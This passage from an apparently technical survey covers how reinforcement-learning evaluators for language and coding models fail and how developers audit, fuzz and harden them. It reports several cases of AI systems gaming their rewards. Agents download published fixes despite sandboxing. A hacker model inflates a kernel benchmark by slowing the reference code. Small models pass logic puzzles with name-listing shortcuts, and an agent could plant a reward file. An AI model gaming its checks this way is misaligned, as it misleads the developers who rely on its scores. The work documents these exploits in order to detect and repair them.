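Training now favours the worse method, and more rollouts only make it do so more reliably. Zarov and colleagues therefore say that false zeros bias learning rather than just adding noise. The policy may learn to avoid large files, long calculations or anything else the server handles badly.

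The usual fix is to remove the affected rollouts before calculating the group's mean. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the order matters. In the group of 16, removing the faulty rollout first leaves 15 equal scores and no update. Removing it after calculating the advantages would still leave the other 15 with +0.26 each. The training described in *iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on another coding model, also calculates the group's statistics without the rollouts it cannot judge. The report warns that scoring them as zero makes a broken server look like a task the model cannot do.

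A developer cannot safely remove every rollout that crashes, because the policy's own program may have caused the crash. Pu and colleagues give a zero to a program that exhausts its memory allowance or never finishes, and remove a rollout only when the server classifies the failure as a server fault. They concede that this classification can be wrong. If the server classifies a crash that the policy caused as a server fault, the policy receives no penalty for it.

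Two developers' accounts suggest that infrastructure faults can greatly affect results. Pu and colleagues trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. Their runs levelled off at a success rate near 47% before they stabilised the server, and comparable runs afterwards reached 73–74%. They cannot separate the gain from removing false zeros from the gain from losing fewer sessions.

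The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how its team first blamed the training algorithm for slow progress and repeated collapses, and spent considerable effort tuning it. An audit then found at least one sandbox failure in about 16% of early rollouts. In one case, settings on the remote machines made the evaluator read the wrong values, which corrupted its verdicts on 6–7% of samples. The repairs reduced the overall error rate to below 2%, and collapses became about ten times rarer.

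Neither account is a controlled comparison, but the second contrasts with the experiments of Plesner and colleagues, in which inverting a random 20% of groups lowered a model's score by less than one point. If the sandbox errors did cause the collapses, they may have done more harm because they depended on what the policy was doing, or because the tasks were much longer than Plesner's short Python exercises. A single fault in the KAT-Coder sandbox could blank out the model's observations for about 40 steps.

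Measures against cheating can create false zeros too. Some evaluators block network access during grading so that an agent cannot download the solution. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) points out that such an evaluator may have only the packages that the reference solution needs. A correct fix that uses another version of a package then fails to build and gets the same score as a wrong one. The reference solution passes, so the standard check on it would not reveal the problem. General Reasoning repaired 23 repositories because the environment had blocked honest work or hidden results. The company now measures such errors in rollouts and lets the evaluator reconsider a block on each later call.

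### Solutions left within reach

The most common fault in the audit, found in 60 repositories, was that the environment gave the agent some form of the reference answer, usually in feedback, metadata or an error message. SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of bug-fixing tasks, listed its hidden tests by name after every failed submission. The repaired environments report only whether the answer was correct, the score and some counts.

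Bug-fixing tasks can also leak their solutions through the repository's history. If the copy in the sandbox includes later versions of the project, it contains the developers' own fix. General Reasoning rebuilt the repositories so that agents could reach nothing later than the task's starting point. In one collection, some agents then downloaded the project or its fix from the internet instead. They did so in 24 of 66 audited sessions, which averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The company responded with network rules that it enforces outside the sandbox, where agents cannot change them.

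Xiaomi encountered the same shortcuts when training its MiMo models. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the company removed later history and leftover build files, blocked network access to published fixes, and set an agent to search the environments for other ways to cheat. The agent found many that the developers had not seen in training. They repaired the environments and repeated the search until the agent found no working exploits.

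That result may not extend to the environments Xiaomi released publicly. General Reasoning used that release and found that 519 of 2,698 coding tasks still had the finished implementation in the repository. The two companies may have looked at different tasks, or Xiaomi may have introduced the leak while preparing the release. Either way, developers need to recheck an environment in their own system, even if it was clean in another developer's.

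Xiaomi also continued its audits during training. On coding tasks, a grading agent compared the rollouts in a group. When it confirmed that a rollout depended on a leaked solution, it set that rollout's reward to zero before the advantages were calculated. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the run. With about 25,000 rollouts per step, 2% would still be 500 per step, and the 2% figure excludes any cheating the auditors did not recognise.

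## What the cases share and how evaluators are tested

The faults in the preceding nine sections differ in how they affected training and in how people found them.

| Case | What testing missed | Error in the score | Effect on the policy | Who found it, and how | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 penalty | Reaching level 25 | Penalised a good result | Unknown | OpenAI, which did not say how | Corrected the code |
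| Open-R1 checker | Unreadable answer keys | Accepted every answer | None under plain GRPO | Users, from log messages and inflated scores | Return no score; read more formats |
| Story questions | Whether the reward model received the story | Accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones | More persuasive, hardly more correct | Chandna and colleagues, by rerunning the code | Supply the story |
| GPU kernels | Other input sizes and values; reused memory | Accepted wrong kernels | Search exploited reused memory; training exploited other gaps | METR and a Twitter user, from implausible speeds and a change of running order | Vary the inputs; run the new kernel first |
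| Software tests | Behaviour that no test exercised | Accepted wrong fixes and rejected right ones | Not measured | Rajan, by running patches beside the reference; OpenAI's engineers, by review | Add tests; complete the instructions |
| Controlled experiments | Planted triggers; weak tests | Mostly accepted wrong answers | From no visible harm to collapse | Researchers, who planted the errors or had a second test suite | Use a correct evaluator on some steps |
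| Language-model judges | Near-empty answers and gibberish | Accepted wrong answers | Collapse in some runs | Researchers, from shrinking answers and a second judge | Train the judge on such answers |
| Leaked reasoning | Whether the grader received the reasoning | Often none | Unknown | Anthropic; OpenAI, by an automatic scan | Keep the reasoning out of the grader's input |
| 147 environments | Fallbacks, constant answers, server faults | Accepted wrong work and rejected right work | Agents used exploits; effect on skill not measured | Zarov and colleagues, mostly from rollouts | 305 fixes during the run |

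Almost none of these faults were visible from the reward curve alone. People found them by reading code, log messages or rollouts, or by using a second evaluator.

Some faults distort only the logged metrics, as when Open-R1's default score inflated the reported accuracy without affecting learning under plain GRPO. A developer who relies on those metrics may stop a run too early or pick the worse of two models. Other faults corrupt learning, as when writing "python" earned full marks and the policy stopped doing arithmetic. Reward then rises while accuracy, measured by a second evaluator, falls. Leaked reasoning can leave both reward and accuracy looking normal, so the developer has to inspect what the grader receives.

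### Tests that need no trained policy

The cheapest tests come before training. A developer can force each branch of the evaluator to run and compare the result with the intended one:

```python
assert score(RIGHT, KEY) == 1
assert score(WRONG, KEY) == 0
assert score(EMPTY, KEY) == 0
assert score(WRONG, UNREADABLE_KEY) is None
assert score(CRASHING_PROGRAM, KEY) == 0
assert score(RIGHT, KEY, server="down") is None
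```

The fourth line would have caught the Open-R1 default. A coverage tool can then list any branch the tests did not execute. Waiting for a rare branch to run by chance takes too long, as the level-25 penalty showed. Constant answers and coin flips should also score about zero, and chance-corrected credit ensures this on average.

A reference solution that passes is only weak evidence that the evaluator is fair. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes a system that builds training environments automatically and screens them before use. An evaluator that requires a value the task never mentions passes this screening because the reference solution contains the value. Of 4,662 environments that had passed, 1,324 accepted none of a teacher model's eight attempts. About a quarter of those were sound but too hard for the teacher. The researchers repaired the other 997 and traced their faults to 33 causes.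 A useful second screen is therefore to run a capable model several times on each task and examine the tasks it never passes.

### Second evaluators and fuzzing

If two evaluators disagree about an answer, at least one is wrong, so a developer can find errors by reading only the disagreements. The second evaluator can be the same software with different settings. Gupta and Joshi report that, in Xin's audit, two configurations of one mathematics library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten correct answers.

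For programming tasks, the second evaluator can be a set of new tests. Rajan describes TestJack, a system that writes tests for each program that has already passed and keeps only the tests that the reference solution passes. It refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) compared evaluators using *fuzzing*, in which a program generates many inputs to try to make other software fail. Ray's fuzzer altered answers by fixed rules, such as putting the right number somewhere in a wrong answer or making a program print the expected output instead of returning it. Each altered answer went to a deliberately careless evaluator and a strict one. The answers that only the careless evaluator accepted showed what needed repair.

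Adding checks one at a time showed which ones reduced the number of wrong answers accepted. A mathematics checker that took the first number in the text as the answer accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28. Checking for contradictory final answers caught none of the 28, but tightening the numerical tolerance caught them all. An evaluator that accepted printed output passed 55 of 100 incorrect short programs. Requiring the exact return value reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

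Ray wrote both the careless evaluators and the rules for attacking them, so these rates do not measure how common such errors are. Tests of existing software are more informative. The Math-Verify library accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of the 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. Those ten contained the right value but did not mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the task requires. A stricter checker accepted all 40 correct answers and none of the 60, but it could not parse 24 of the 100 answers, while Math-Verify could not parse 10. A tool for checking structured data accepted none of 80 wrong inputs, but only because it could not parse any of them. Parsing failures therefore need a separate count, as in Xin's audit.

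Fuzzing and deliberate attacks can find different faults. On 61 science tasks, Rajan's attacking agent never got a wrong solution accepted, but small changes to the reference solution's output exposed loose checks that the attacks had missed.

### Equivalent forms of the same task

A developer can also change the task and score the same answer again. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle gives facts about some trains, such as the colours of their cars, and lists which ones go east. The model must write a rule that explains the pattern, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. An ordinary evaluator checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

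Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and applied the model's rule to the renamed puzzle. A list of names no longer works after the renaming, while a rule about red cars still does. Rules that depend on names less obviously also fail, such as a rule that a train goes east if it has one of several named cars.

On the 250 hardest puzzles, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano found a genuine rule for 3% but passed the ordinary check with a shortcut on 184 (74%). The full GPT-5 used a shortcut on just one puzzle. GPT-4o and other models that had presumably not been trained with verifiable rewards never used shortcuts.

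A training experiment gives more direct evidence that the evaluator matters. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps. With the ordinary evaluator, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles began to diverge at about step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With a reward based on the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. Each result comes from a single run.

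An equivalent-task test exposes a shortcut only if the change to the task affects something the shortcut depends on. In General Reasoning's C compiler environment, an agent could still look up stored results after variables were renamed, because its lookup table did not depend on variable names.

### Checks while the policy trains

Tests before training cannot include every kind of answer that the policy will later learn to give. The evaluator should therefore log which branch produced each score and whether anything failed, with a separate label for server failures. If the share of rollouts scored by a fallback rises from 0.1% to 5%, a developer should investigate even if the reward curve looks smooth.

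The highest-scoring rollouts and large clusters of rollouts with exactly the same score are good places to look for exploits, as in General Reasoning's audits. Zarov and colleagues confirmed each finding in the raw event logs before acting on it.

Records kept in a sandbox may be unreliable if the agent has administrator rights there. In one of General Reasoning's environments, the test runner read the reward from a file that an agent could have planted. The company's server now compares the tools and test inputs in the sandbox with a baseline taken before the agent started. The comparison uses each file's change time, which the agent cannot reset because it does not control the system clock.

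A developer also needs an evaluator that never contributes to the reward. If it is run on 400 rewarded rollouts per check and disagrees with the reward on 5% of them, the standard error is about one percentage point. A rise to 10% at a later check would then be unlikely to be due to chance.

These checks need to be frequent because policies can find errors quickly. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, one evaluator was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, so checks every 100 steps would have come too late.

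### Models that attack and repair evaluators

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to find exploits and repair the evaluator. One language model, the hacker, tries to earn full marks without doing the task. A second, the fixer, changes the evaluator to reject the exploit. A third, the solver, then attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the change only if the solver passes.

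The hacker could read the evaluator's code, which helped it find weaknesses that other attackers missed. KernelBench measures a new kernel's speed against a reference program, so slowing the reference makes the kernel look faster. One hacker located the reference in memory and made it do extra work before each timed run, which produced an apparent speedup of 93,862×. An attacker without access to the code never tried this in 49 attempts.

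The hacker and fixer used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. After hardening, the success rate of attacks on KernelBench fell from 76% to zero for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7, but the final evaluator also rejected every legitimate kernel.

To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used the reference solution instead of a solver on KernelBench. The reference never calls `load_inline`, the standard PyTorch function for adding custom GPU code, so it still passed after the fixer blocked that function. After the researchers had the fixer relax two restrictions, 98% of Gemini's honest kernels and 92% of Opus's passed, and the attacks still failed.

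The loop did use a solver on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate without hints fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, but the share of its honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. Changing the evaluator alone cannot fix some tasks. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but this leaves the same result in the test container as only deleting it.

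Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, added more protection for honest solutions. Their system first moves grading to a separate sandbox, which receives only selected output files. It then alternates between attacks and repairs for up to 15 rounds. Each repair must pass a review, and the repaired evaluator must accept a stored set of honest solutions and a new solution written by a model that has seen neither the reference nor the evaluator's code.

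The table shows how Claude Opus 5 did on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks whose evaluators a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, had hardened.

| Evaluator | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed without hints | Attacks that succeed with published exploits | Attacks that succeed with the evaluator's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
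| Full hardening | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Hardening without the three checks on repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

The separate sandbox caused most of the fall from 69.9% to 12.1%. Without hints, attacks still succeeded on only 18 of the 102 tasks, where about two-thirds of attempts worked. A policy in training could learn to exploit those tasks reliably.

Attackers that could read the hardened evaluator's code still succeeded 63.1% of the time. A policy in training usually cannot read the code, but it makes far more attempts than the three per task in this test, so 12.1% may understate the risk.

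Zeng and colleagues also compared repeated rounds with a single repair based on up to 15 attacks collected beforehand. With the same checks on repairs, 24.5% of attacks made without hints still succeeded after the single repair, about twice as many as after full hardening. In one task, successive hackers first disabled a comparison function from the NumPy library and then overwrote the fixer's replacement for it. Each repair exposed the next weakness, which could not happen with a fixed collection of attacks.

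Neither study trained a policy on the hardened environments. Rajan cites another project, Arctic-SWE, that strengthened the tests in three training collections and reports gains from training on them. But in Zhang's MBPP experiment, stronger tests improved small models by only 0.20 points. The benefit probably depends on how much the policy can exploit the original tests.

### What the training record cannot reveal

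All of these methods use information about correctness from outside the reward. Such information is necessary because, as Moya and colleagues proved, the training record can be identical whether or not the evaluator accepts wrong answers.

Knowing that an evaluator makes errors is not enough to identify them. Suppose the policy gives two answers, X and Y, that the evaluator accepts, and only one is correct. The training record of rewards, probabilities and gradients is the same whichever one it is. Moya and colleagues prove that for any accepted answer, a monitor with only this record has at least a 50% chance of mislabelling it in some case that fits the record. Nor can any method guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. An update that makes X rarer does damage if X is the correct answer and helps only if it is wrong. Penalties for moving away from the original model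 have the same limitation because they use no further information about correctness.

The proof allows for any accepted answer to be wrong, but developers usually know more about which answers could be correct. Anyone can see that "{" is not the answer to an arithmetic problem. A cluster of identical scores can also help developers find rollouts worth reading, though it does not prove that the answers are wrong.

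Moya and colleagues use outside audits to change the training itself. An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is really correct. At each step, their method adds a correction u to the ordinary update:

u = −λ P ∇p_A

Here p_A is the probability that the policy gives one of the wrong answers the audits found. Its gradient, ∇p_A, is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest, and the minus sign reverses that direction. The factor λ sets the strength of the correction, and P removes the part that would change the overall acceptance rate.

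Suppose an ordinary update would raise the acceptance rate by 2 percentage points, 1.5 from wrong answers and 0.5 from correct ones. The correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, so if it takes 2.5 points from wrong answers, it must add 2.5 to correct ones. The combined update lowers wrong answers by 1 point and raises correct ones by 3. Without P, the correction might suppress correct answers too, as it did at first in one of the researchers' simpler experiments.

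The correction must be strong enough to outweigh the reward's push towards errors. If it is, and the audits cover every accepted error that the policy makes, the share q of wrong answers among accepted ones obeys

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + D / (4λκ)

where t is training time, κ measures how effective the correction is at its weakest, and D is the greatest push towards errors. The initial share of errors fades exponentially, but a constant push can leave a remainder. Doubling λ halves the bound on that remainder, provided that κ and D stay the same.

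In the digit-replacement experiment, only 2.2% of answers were correct after ordinary GRPO. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the method audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it audited a random quarter of them. Partial auditing probably worked because most wrong answers came from copying the same kind of misleading hint, so correcting some examples affected the rest.

A program could check those digits with almost no computation. If half of the roughly 25,000 rollouts per step in a run the size of Xiaomi's were accepted, auditing a quarter of those would mean about 3,100 audits per step, too many for people to do by hand. The theory also assumes that the evaluator never rejects a correct answer. If it did, accepted correct answers could become more common while rejected correct ones disappeared even faster.

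### How many rewarded rollouts to audit

An audit that only measures the error share needs far fewer labels. By the rule of three, if about 300 randomly chosen rewarded rollouts contain no errors, the error share is below 1% with 95% confidence. A developer who wants to allow for a few errors needs to set a larger sample size beforehand.

| Errors found | Rollouts needed for the same 1% bound |
|---|---|
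| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

At ten minutes each, 300 audits take 50 hours. Software tasks may take longer. The review of SWE-bench Pro took about 33 minutes per task, including repairs, and at that rate 300 audits would take 166 hours.

An audit's bound on the error rate applies only to the policy that produced the audited rollouts. If 0.5% of rewarded answers are wrong, an audit of 300 has a 22% chance of finding no errors. If the ratio of wrong to correct answers among rewarded rollouts then doubles every ten steps, it grows 1,024-fold in 100 steps, at which point 84% of rewarded answers are wrong.

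An overall bound can also hide one broken environment. If 147 environments contribute equally to the rewarded rollouts and every rewarded answer in one of them is wrong, the overall error share is only 0.68%. A random audit of 300 rewarded rollouts would miss that environment about 13% of the time. Auditing two from each environment would take 294 audits and always include it.

### Repairs that reject correct work

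Both hacker-fixer studies found that hardening an evaluator can make it reject honest solutions. Rajan cites a study in which only 9.21% of test suites written by language models both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones. A repair therefore needs testing on several correct solutions by different authors. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new honest one because the repair had left out a file that solution needed. The fixer then restored the file and kept its new checks.

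Some false rejections may be acceptable, because they did less lasting harm than false acceptances in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. This favours a strict evaluator in training, as long as the policy can find another accepted way to give a correct answer. But a strict evaluator also understates the policy's ability, so a developer may want a more lenient one for measurement.

### Blind spots that two evaluators share

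A held-out evaluator is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the reward function. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. This corresponds to an average correlation ρ of about 0.44 under the usual formula for correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Suppose two judges each accept 10% of wrong answers. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same wrong answer 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.44, both accept it

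0.1² + 0.44 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 5%

of the time. Agreement between them is then much weaker evidence than it seems.

Capable policies may make this worse. In Zhang's exploratory test, two frontier models only weakly recognised their own accepted errors. Even the best judge did far better on a weaker policy's errors. Zhang also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, using it can at best halve the number of trusted labels an evaluation needs.

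The held-out evaluator should work differently from the reward function. If a language model supplies the reward, the second evaluator might run code or compare answers by rules. If the reward comes from tests, a person might read the patch or someone else might write new tests. Human auditors also miss errors. If they notice only 80% of wrong answers, 300 audits that find no errors put the upper bound on the true error rate at about 1.25%, not 1%. A developer can measure the auditors' detection rate by mixing known wrong answers into the audit and counting how many they catch.
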